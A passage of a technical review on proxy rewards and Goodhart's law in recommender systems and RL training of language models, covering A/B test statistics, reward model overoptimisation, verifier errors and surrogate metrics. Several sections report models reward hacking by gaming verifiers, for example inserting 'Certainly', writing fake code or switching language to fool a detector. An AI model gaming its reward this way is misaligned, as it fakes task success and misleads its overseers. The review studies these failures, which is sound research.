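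In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) consider reward noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the model's actions. They confirm that this noise adds no bias to the policy gradient and prove that the variance it adds is at most proportional to the noise variance divided by the number of recorded runs. With a fixed measurement budget, it is therefore better to buy more cheap measurements if doubling the spending on each one cuts the noise variance by less than half. This favours quick, noisy signals, but only when their errors are unrelated to what the model does.

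### External factors that do bias the result

The argument that u adds no bias requires u to be independent of the model's action, given the circumstances the training program takes into account. Choosing randomly between home screens on the same day guarantees this independence. Independence can fail when the mix of actions changes over time.

Suppose the service launches a new model cautiously, giving it 10% of recommendations on Friday and 50% on Saturday. Members have more time at the weekend, so they finish more of what they start. The new model is worse by one percentage point on both days:

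| | Old model: share finished | New model: share finished |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 20% of 900,000 | 19% of 100,000 |
| Saturday | 30% of 500,000 | 29% of 500,000 |
| Both days together | 23.6% | 27.3% |

The combined figures make the new model look almost four points better only because most of its recommendations came on Saturday. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, a paper based on experiments at Microsoft, warns that gradual launches can easily lead teams to pick the wrong winner in this way. Comparing the models within each day gives the right answer.

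A learning system can create the same problem automatically. A bandit algorithm shifts traffic towards whichever option seems best, so the mix of options changes from day to day. *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (Qin and Russo, 2022) simulated a week-long test on 700 users, 100 a day, in which the day of the week affected the results. Standard Thompson sampling, which shows each option with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far, treats all days as alike. It failed to gather the information needed to choose a good option by the end of the week. A version that adjusted for the day chose a nearly optimal option. So did a test that split traffic equally, although it showed users more of the weaker options.

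Qin and Russo also adjusted for the day in another popular type of bandit algorithm, which favours options whose results remain uncertain, but the algorithm still did badly.

Logs from an earlier model can introduce a similar bias if that model showed different things to different kinds of people. In the earlier example, half the members have free evenings and renew at 95%, while the busy half renew at 85%. Suppose the old model showed a screen of short episodes to 80% of the members with free evenings and 20% of the busy ones, and that the screen had no effect on anyone. Members who saw it would renew at 93% and the rest at 87%. A program trained on this log without accounting for free time would learn to show short episodes to everybody. Cai and colleagues name both weekends and highly active users as sources of bias in Kuaishou's data on return visits.

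The crudest mistake is to judge a new model by comparing the metric before and after its launch. *AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much user behaviour varied on a popular short-video app, in a sample of about 27,000 users and 1.2 million interactions. The average probability of a user returning the next day was about 70% in one week and about 81% in the next. If the company had launched a new model between those two weeks, a before-and-after comparison would have made it look as if the model had raised retention by eleven points.

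Xue and colleagues used only interactions from the start of each session, to limit the influence of the app's earlier recommendations, and found no clear pattern across days or hours in how often people interacted. Earlier recommendations may have caused some of the eleven-point difference, but sampling error can't explain a gap that large. Rates of following and commenting also varied widely, while click rates were far steadier. Sampling error may well explain those swings, since the sample contained only 310 follows and 411 comments.

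Xue and colleagues also designed a ranking system that adapts to such changes and tested it live for two weeks, averaging 25 million active users a day. It raised the average return rate over seven days by 0.138 per thousand (reported uncertainty ±0.089) compared with Kuaishou's earlier retention-trained ranker. The difference between the two weeks was hundreds of times larger than this effect.

### How large a test has to be

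Random assignment takes care of differences between weeks, but differences between individuals still make the estimated effect noisy. The best-known measurements of this noise come from advertising. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 randomised experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, covering $2.8 million of online advertising in total. Although most of the experiments reached millions of customers, the median 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. A typical experiment therefore could not distinguish a very profitable campaign from one that lost much of the money spent on it.

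The working paper *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013) explains why with a representative retail campaign. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person. Sales over the period average $7 per person, but most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. Whether someone saw the ad explains about 0.0005% of the variation in sales.

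With two million people split evenly between the two groups, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this effect about 95% of the time. With 200,000 people, it would miss the effect 74% of the time. Distinguishing a 10% return from breaking even is much harder, and the median retail experiment would have needed 61 times as many people to do it reliably.

Comparisons without random assignment are even less reliable, because advertisers choose whom to target. Lewis and Rao describe an advertisement that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 for each extra sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who see it were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, the difference in purchases between the two groups will be about 600 times the effect of the advertisement. A company that trains a recommender on logged purchases faces a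 similar problem, since the recommender also targets people who are likely to buy.

Lewis and Rao's formula for the expected test statistic also gives the sample size for the video service. With n people in each group, the statistic is the effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, times √(n/2). For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level (two-sided), it has to be about 2.8, which gives

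n per group ≈ 16 × variance of the outcome / effect²

Each renewal is a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 90%, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For a 0.2-point effect the service needs 16 × 0.09 / 0.002², or 360,000 members per group. The same formula can be applied to the expected gains from launching the best of 100 versions:

| Effect-level correlation | Expected gain in the renewal rate | Members needed per group |
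|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 points | 360,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 points | 0.9 million |
| 0.1 | 0.025 points | 23 million |

The expected gain is proportional to the effect-level correlation, so the sample needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of that correlation. If the correlation is one-eighth as large, the test must be 64 times as large. With a correlation of 0.1, the service would need 46 million members in total, but it has only ten million.

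A change in the proxy is much easier to detect. If members finish six titles a month on average, with a standard deviation of six, then 1,600 members per group are enough to detect a 10% rise. Within a month, the team can be confident that its model raised completed plays but still know almost nothing about its effect on renewals.

Suppose the service tests the 0.025-point improvement on half a million members per group anyway. The estimated difference has a standard error of 0.06 points, so the result will be statistically significant only about 7% of the time. A significant estimate will be at least 0.12 points in either direction, almost five times the true effect, and will have the wrong sign about one time in eight. Lewis and Rao warn of the same exaggeration in small advertising experiments. A company that judges its models by its few significant results will overestimate what they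 have achieved.

A longer test helps because small monthly gains add up. If the effect lasts, about 28.34% of the original members remain after twelve renewals with the new model, compared with 28.24% with the old one. This difference is almost four times as large as after one month, and the service needs about 3.6 million members per group instead of 23 million. The two groups would still include most of its members, and the service would have to keep both models unchanged for a year.

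### What each remedy removes

Running a control group at the same time as the new model cancels out differences that affect both groups equally, such as the eleven-point difference between Xue and colleagues' two weeks. It doesn't remove the variation between individuals, and the effect itself may still change with the season. A model that helps in December, when people have time to explore the catalogue, may do nothing in June. Qin and Russo note that people who run ordinary A/B tests assume the option that did best over a couple of weeks will keep doing well.

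Data from before the test can remove some of the individual variation. Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, introduced a method called CUPED that does for an A/B test what a baseline does for training. The analyst adjusts each person's outcome for their earlier behaviour:

adjusted outcome = outcome − slope × (earlier behaviour − average earlier behaviour)

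The slope comes from a regression of the outcome on earlier behaviour. Random assignment makes earlier behaviour the same in both groups on average, so the adjustment doesn't change the expected difference between them. The adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between earlier behaviour and the outcome. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, CUPED cut the variance by about 50%, the same reduction as doubling the number of users would give. The data used for the adjustment must come from before the test, because adjusting for something like completed plays during the test could remove part of the effect the company wants to measure.

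CUPED would help the video service much less. In the free-time example, the two halves of the membership renew at 95% and 85%. Even if the service knew which half each member belonged to, this would explain only 0.05² / 0.09, or 2.8%, of the variance in renewals. The sample needed to detect a 0.025-point gain would fall from 23 million to 22.4 million per group. A training baseline that used the same information would have the same limit, because whether a particular member renews this month is mostly unpredictable. Even with a reduction as large as Bing's, the service would still need 11.5 million members per group.

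Kuaishou's method of dividing each return time by a predicted one also reduces the noise from predictable differences between users. Unlike subtracting a baseline, division changes the training objective. Bringing a user back an hour sooner counts much more if the predicted return time was two hours than if it was two days. Cai and colleagues also cap the ratio at three, so a user who stays away ten times as long as predicted counts the same as one who stays away three times as long. The cap prevents a few long absences from dominating training, but some of those absences may matter most for retention.

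None of these methods strengthens a weak causal link between the proxy and the business metric. Timor and colleagues make the distinction precise by considering a reward that differs from the true one by an amount that depends on the model's actions. The expected squared error of the estimated gradient is then

variance of one run / number of runs + (size of the gradient of the average reward error)²

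More data and a good baseline reduce only the variance term. The other term, which comes from the mismatch between the proxy and the business metric, doesn't depend on the number of runs. If short episodes raise completed plays but not renewals, a model trained on completed plays will still learn to show short episodes, and it will learn this faster with more data.

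## Training experiments in which the true objective is known

The theory so far describes what follows from given flaws in a proxy reward. In a training experiment, researchers create the flaws themselves. They choose a true reward that, unlike the video service's renewals, a computer can calculate for any output. They then train a model on a degraded version of that reward and score the result on both versions.

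### A program in place of human judges

Chatbot developers often train on a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. Collecting enough of these choices to trace overoptimisation from start to finish would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a reward model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They treated this model as the "gold" standard and used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels.

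They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the distance from the original model, d, as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000.

As d grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two curves fitted the gold score well:

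best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets the early gains, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce them. The gold score peaks where the curve's slope is zero. Best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. The team chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it at n = 60,000.

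Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't. A larger language model started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising KL divergence during training had the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

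As explained earlier, independent, light-tailed error would only have slowed the rise in the gold score, so something else must have caused the fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

Those models are small by today's standards, but the curve also fits later results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn directly from comparisons, and found that they overoptimise even without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, the formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

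The 2022 experiments left the role of data unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that each proxy could deliver grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. (For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.) The expected maximum of many normal draws grows in the same way, and in a simplified model Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain cannot exceed

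σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Optimising much further than log(pM) wastes effort and risks overoptimisation. Random noise that changed a third of the labels left the shape of the curve intact. The experiments used best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers, so the law has yet to face actual reinforcement learning.

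More data improves these proxies because the gold model provides every label. But logging more completed plays would not strengthen the link between the video service's proxy and renewals.

### How often the true reward falls, and why

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the fall also occurs outside language models. They used small artificial problems that a computer can solve exactly: grids, grids with a cliff the agent may slip off, random networks of states, and branching trees. For each problem, they drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward in ten proportions to make proxies of varying quality. They varied how hard the agent optimised each proxy, from acting at random to optimising it perfectly.

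The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how the rewards were drawn, so it isn't an estimate of how often companies' proxies fail. The experiments do show that the true reward can fall without a neural network or a noisy reward.

Their explanation is geometric. They represent each policy as a point in a high-dimensional space, with coordinates that give how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Each reward is a direction in that space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

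For example, a person might be walking across a flat field where the proxy reward is distance east and the true reward is distance north-east, 45 degrees away. In the open, each metre walked east adds 0.71 metres of true reward. The walker then reaches a wall that runs 70 degrees south of due east, and can get further east only by following it south. Each metre along the wall still adds 0.34 metres to the proxy, but takes 0.42 metres off the true reward.

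In the open field, the true reward rises in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two directions, as in the earlier formula for small training steps, but that formula fails at the wall. The video service might reach its wall after replacing every title that members tend to abandon. Completed plays and satisfaction rise together until then, but afterwards the easiest way to add plays may be to swap good films for short episodes.

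Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop once a further unit of movement adds less than sin θ times as much proxy reward as it did in the open. For the walker, θ is 45° and sin θ is 0.71. A unit of movement along the wall adds only 0.34 times as much proxy reward as in the open, so under this rule the walker should stop at the wall.

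The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it has to protect against every possible true reward within the angle θ. If the true reward had been distance south-east, which is also 45 degrees from east, each metre along the wall would have added 0.91 metres, and stopping would have been a mistake. In the four-fifths of experiments without a fall, stopping early could only reduce the true reward. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on θ, which a company won't have if it doesn't know its effect-level correlation.

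### A correlation that breaks under training

People choose a proxy because it seemed to track the outcome in behaviour they had already seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this in *Correlated Proxies*. They count a reward as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions of a starting policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for that proxy gets less true reward than the starting policy. The definition therefore excludes rewards that never tracked the true one and policies that improve the true reward by a disappointing amount.

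One of their simulations has a few self-driving cars merging into traffic among human drivers. The true reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. A policy trained on average speed blocked the on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely.

The correlation in this definition describes behaviour under one existing policy. That makes it more like a company's user-level correlation than its effect-level one, and Laidlaw and colleagues work out how far such a correlation can be trusted. With r for the correlation, and both gains measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, they prove that

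true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much more often the new policy reaches states and actions that were rare under the old one. For a new policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.375 if r is 0.8. If r is 0.1, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.95, so a weakly correlated proxy guarantees almost nothing once behaviour changes a lot.

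The formula suggests subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward during training. This penalty compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. The usual penalty for chatbots compares the probabilities of individual actions under the two policies, so it can miss small changes that add up. In a simulation of diabetes care whose proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed the action probabilities but pushed blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

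The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and each row has its own units.

| Simulation | Starting policy | Trained on proxy, no penalty | Usual penalty | Proposed penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
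| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty did worse than the starting policy every time, though several of the simulations were already known examples of reward hacking. A penalty can keep a policy near familiar behaviour, but it can't make up for what the proxy omits. The proposed penalty achieved more than 80% of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin dosing simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, whose proxy left out the political cost of restrictions.

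For the chatbot, the two penalties gave almost the same result because each conversation consists of a single answer, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states. A recommender that serves the same member for months is closer to the insulin case. The results also depend on choosing the best penalty strength, which is easy when the true reward is available and much harder when it takes months to measure.

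### Random and systematic errors

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models in mathematics and programming, replaces the reward model with a program called a verifier. The verifier gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the key or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Verifiers make mistakes, and researchers can add more on purpose to compare different kinds of error.

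Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at random with probability f⁺ and rejects right ones at random with probability f⁻. Then

average reward = f⁺ + (1 − f⁺ − f⁻) × true reward

Training usually compares answers to the same question with one another, so the constant f⁺ drops out, leaving the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − f⁺ − f⁻. The external noise discussed earlier leaves the average gradient unchanged, but random flips shrink it because they take reward from right answers and give it to wrong ones. The gradient still points in the right direction as long as J is positive.

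In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026), El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues flipped rewards at known rates while training small language models. One Qwen model, from Alibaba, reached 74.3% on school mathematics problems with a correct verifier, 69.4% with a J of 0.7, 62.2% with 0.3, and 48.4% with 0.1. The flips lowered final accuracy rather than only slowing training, partly because training also penalised distance from the original model, and the flips weakened the reward but not this penalty. The effect varied widely between models. On a harder test with a J of 0.3, a Llama model from Meta lost almost none of its accuracy, while another Qwen model lost more than half.

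If a team knows the error rates, it can undo the shrinkage. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of real reward models on a sample of answers known to be right or wrong, then used them to correct the rewards. This raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points. The correction assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right.

Many verifier errors depend on features of the answer other than its correctness, and a model can learn to exploit them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied these systematic errors using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct verifier, their models improved from about 20% to 90%. They then gave the verifier one flaw at a time.

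Wrongly rejecting correct answers mostly just slowed learning, even when the flaw was extreme. One verifier rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese, and an OLMo model (from the Allen Institute for AI) inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then learned the arithmetic.

Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, accuracy improved and then stalled, because by about step 50 nearly every answer earned the reward and there was nothing left to learn from. Another verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model added the word to otherwise sensible working, and its accuracy levelled off. When the required word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

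Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start and whether answers that show it tend to be better or worse than average. A common behaviour that goes with worse answers leads to collapse. If the behaviour goes with better answers, accuracy usually levels off, and a rare behaviour that goes with worse answers tends to disappear. The overall error rate at the start predicted the outcome of training poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produces fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but the models trained that way did worse.

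In the running example, a short episode that a member finishes while half asleep corresponds to a wrongly accepted answer. Renewals may level off if the model can add such plays without displacing good recommendations, but they may fall if these episodes fill the home screen. Random logging errors in the same number of plays would be much less dangerous.

Using a correct verifier on one training step in ten was enough to get past the plateaus. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and the models usually kept the rewarded habit anyway. A company that sees renewals monthly can't check its reward nearly that often.

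Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and similarly concluded that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how common the error is. In one experiment they cite, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions at random lowered final accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, stock opening phrases could fool the language model that served as the judge, and 94% of the trained model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". The evidence comes from a narrow set of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

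### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Taken at face value, this would mean that a proxy's link to the true objective hardly matters.

A random reward is unrelated to the model's actions, so its expected gradient is zero. If the score rises anyway, something other than information in the reward must be causing it. Shao and colleagues attribute such a rise to clipping, a safeguard in the GRPO training method that limits how much one round of updates can change each word's probability.

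If clipping limits changes in a word's probability to 20% either way, it never blocks an upward push on a word with a probability of 0.9, because the probability reaches 1 before it can rise by 20%. Clipping does block downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. Random pushes in both directions therefore make likely words even more likely. The Qwen model already often reasoned in computer code, which tended to help it, and random rewards raised the frequency of code reasoning from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from random rewards.

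Oertell, Zhan and colleagues responded by changing the training method. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient more closely than GRPO does, left the Qwen model's accuracy flat under random rewards and improved it under correct ones. GRPO raised accuracy in one random-reward run and lowered it in another. In a separate test without a language model, which offered a choice between two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.

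This shows how training can drift when the reward carries no information, but not why the drift helped so much on this test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions, so random rewards only prompted it to recall the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the Qwen model could complete 55% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each one, while a Llama model could complete 4%. Random rewards brought no meaningful gain on newly generated calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also describes the effect as a switch from reasoning to memory.

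*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that contamination does not explain its own results and that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) weakens a purely Qwen-based explanation. It reports training an early version of an OLMo model on meaningless strings of words with random rewards. When the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Since the training data contained no real problems and the rewards no information about correctness, the model must already have had most of the ability.

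Researchers still dispute the exact mechanism, but under all of these explanations the model learns no mathematics from the reward. Similarly, if a company's business metric improves after it trains a model on clicks, the gain might have come from the training procedure or from abilities the model already had. Training a second model on the same data with the clicks randomly shuffled would help show whether the information in the clicks contributed to the gain.

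### Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better one

Teams usually choose a reward model or verifier by its accuracy on a fixed set of examples, which works as a rough filter. In one experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

Finer differences in accuracy are a less reliable guide to the results of training. Replacing a rule-based program with a far more accurate verifier raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on a standard test than specialised reward models, but training with it produced better models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected proxies of different sizes to withstand optimisation equally well if they had the same error on held-out comparisons, but found only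 weak evidence for this.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers counts all its mistakes equally, but training pushes the model toward the answers the judge wrongly rewards. A judge that is wrong about one answer in a hundred can be useless if the model learns to produce that kind of answer every time. The answers also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. They recommend measuring errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Netflix saw better offline scores followed by flat A/B tests, which may be partly the same problem.

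### What a calculated objective leaves out

In all these experiments the true objective is a formula or a program. It scores every output immediately, and price rises and rival releases don't affect it, so the researchers can see exactly where the true reward peaks. The video service would have to find that peak using a renewal rate that arrives a month late and has a sampling error larger than most of the effects the service is looking for. The experiments show that overoptimisation happens, but they don't show whether a company would notice it.

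Most of the proxies also start with a much stronger link to the true objective than completed plays may have to renewals. The smaller reward models learned from the gold model's own labels, and most verifiers are right most of the time. Random rewards, at the other extreme, have no link to the true objective. Few of these experiments cover a proxy with a weak but real effect on an outcome that depends mostly on other things.

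The simulated objective also stays fixed. Real members get bored, change their habits and learn to ignore recommendations that have disappointed them, so a completed play may be worth less after a year of the new model than at the start.

Even the "true" reward can be a flawed proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement, and they left one cell of their table empty because a chatbot could exploit that model with enough optimisation.

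## What archives of past A/B tests show about proxies

No company can calculate its true objective for every output, but a large one can use its past A/B tests to evaluate a proxy. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year. Each test measures how one change affected many metrics, so an analyst can check whether the changes that raised the proxy also tended to raise the business metric.

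The video service can plot each past test as a point on a graph, with the estimated effect on completed plays on the horizontal axis and the estimated effect on the renewal rate on the vertical axis. If the points slope upwards, changes that raised plays usually raised renewals too. The correlation across the points estimates the effect-level correlation. The slope predicts how much the renewal rate will rise for each extra completed play, so the service can use it to judge a new test that ends before most members have renewed.

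Judging a proxy by past A/B tests assumes that the next change will resemble earlier ones. It also relies on estimated effects, whose sampling errors can make a useless proxy look good.

### Early readings of the same metric

Most of the encouraging evidence concerns proxies that are early readings of the business metric. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined whether Netflix could decide its tests after two weeks instead of two months. Their 200 tests of personalisation algorithms had 1,098 arms (groups of members who all get the same version). For each arm, they used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its daily average over 63 days. The prediction and the full 63 days of data gave the same verdict on an arm (better, worse or no significant difference) about 95% of the time.

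That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most changes had no detectable effect. About 79% of the 63-day verdicts were "no significant difference", so a rule that always gave this answer would have matched about 79% of them. The published percentages are also slightly inconsistent. About 86.5% of the two-week verdicts were "no significant difference", about 7.5 points more than at 63 days, so the verdicts must disagree on at least about 7.5% of arms.

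Launch decisions are a harder test. Suppose Netflix launches every version with a significantly positive effect. Zhang and colleagues give two figures for how well the two-week prediction would do:

- **Precision of 79%:** of every 100 versions that the prediction would launch, 79 also had a significantly positive effect after 63 days.
- **Recall of 65%:** of every 100 versions that the 63-day results would launch, the prediction finds 65.

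The paper's main text distinguishes the two figures, though its abstract reads as if both were recall. The false launches were fairly harmless, since none of those versions was significantly worse than the old one after 63 days. Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed launches. Two-week tests would leave room for up to four times as many tests, so the faster method would more than make up for those misses if teams have enough ideas worth testing.

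The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop, who came from 15 platforms and four universities, broadly agreed. They considered sign reversals rare and found it hard to improve on the metric's short-run value as a proxy. Sigerson and colleagues also cite a 2012 paper in which Microsoft researchers looked for a significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction and found none.

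*Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) examines three common proxies at the short-video platform ShareChat: daily active users, a count of users and days with at least one positive engagement, and time spent. In past tests with a known outcome, none of them disagreed in sign with the north star metric. Using all three reduced the number of missed effects by 35% compared with daily active users alone. However, a test had a known outcome only if the team had already confirmed a clear winner, so the check couldn't reveal failures among small or ambiguous changes.

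These proxies are much more strongly linked to their targets than clicks are to renewals. The Netflix target contains its proxy, because the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average. A monthly subscription service may have no such early measurement, because about half of its members have not yet reached a renewal date after two weeks. The workshop's participants named other cases where early measurements work poorly, including brand-new products, platforms where a change can raise revenue now but reduce engagement, and rare purchases such as travel bookings.

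An early measurement can also have the right sign but be far off in size. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at the internet radio service Pandora that randomly divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups and kept each group on its own level of advertising for 21 months. The heaviest level had more than twice as many ads as the lightest. In the long run, listeners reacted three times as strongly to the ads as a one-month test would have indicated.

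The Pandora trial also let researchers compare its experimental result with estimates from ordinary records, which a company with few long tests might use to learn the link between short-run and long-run behaviour. Sigerson and colleagues report that the observational estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even when analysts used detailed statistical controls or followed the same people over time. One likely reason is differences in how much free time listeners had.

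A biased model can still lead to good launch decisions, because the model only has to get the sign of the effect right. Two organisations at the workshop reported that decisions based on such models mostly matched decisions based on long-term results. The participants cautioned that checks like these often have too little statistical power to reveal a bad surrogate.

### Sensitive metrics agree less with the goal

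A company without a usable early reading of its goal has to choose among metrics that are further from it. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 tests of a large recommender system at Google. Their north star was daily active users in the last week of a 30-day test. For each metric, they calculated sensitivity (the share of tests that had a significant effect on it) and the correlation between the tests' short-term effects on the metric and their long-term effects on the north star.

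Metrics with higher correlation tended to have lower sensitivity. The short-term value of daily active users had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity. This is probably because a click depends mostly on what is on the screen, so a new ranking can easily change it, while the decision to come back the next day depends on many other things in a person's life.

To find the best compromises, Zito and colleagues took weighted averages of several metrics and kept the Pareto optimal ones, those that no other average could beat on one count without doing worse on the other. They followed one of these through more than 500 later tests, where it showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as short-term daily active users did. When the long-term effect was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy was never significant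 in the opposite direction from the long-term metric in these tests. Elsewhere the team had seen such conflicts in less than 1% of tests.

Tripuraneni and colleagues found less encouraging evidence about the strength of these links. They evaluated three metrics hand-picked by experts, using 307 tests of an industrial recommender with roughly one million to one hundred million users each. The table shows the correlation between the measured effects on each metric and the true long-term effects, adjusted for sampling error in the long-term metric.

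| Proxy | Share of tests with a significant effect | Correlation with the true long-term effect |
|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 6% | 0.17 |
| Metric 2 | 37% | 0.26 |
| Metric 3 | 17% | 0.03 |
| Best combination of the three | 18% | 0.30 |

Metric 3 had seemed reasonable to the team, but it was almost useless. Even the best combination of metrics had a correlation of only 0.30 with the true long-term effect. Under the normal model described earlier, such a proxy has the same sign as the true effect in about 60% of tests. A team that used it to choose which of many versions to launch would get 30% of the gain it would get if it knew the true effects.

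A sign agreement of 60% is compatible with the finding that conflicts are rare, because Zito and colleagues, like the Microsoft researchers, counted a conflict only when both effects were statistically significant. In most tests, at least one effect is not significant. Most of the disagreements happen in tests where the long-term effect is too small to detect. A large, visible mistake is therefore unlikely, but a company could still make many small ones over years of launches.

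### How chance makes a useless proxy look good

An A/B test estimates the effects on the proxy and on the business metric from the same people, so chance differences between the randomly assigned groups can push both estimates in the same direction.

Suppose the video service tests a change that does nothing, with 10,000 members in each group. As before, half of all members have free evenings (ten titles a month, 95% renewal) and half are busy (two titles, 85%). Random assignment rarely divides them perfectly evenly. Suppose that 50.5% of the group with the new version have free evenings, compared with 49.5% of the group with the old one. Even with no other source of chance variation, the test will then appear to show two gains:

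- The new group finishes 6.04 titles on average and the old group 5.96, an apparent gain of 0.08 titles.
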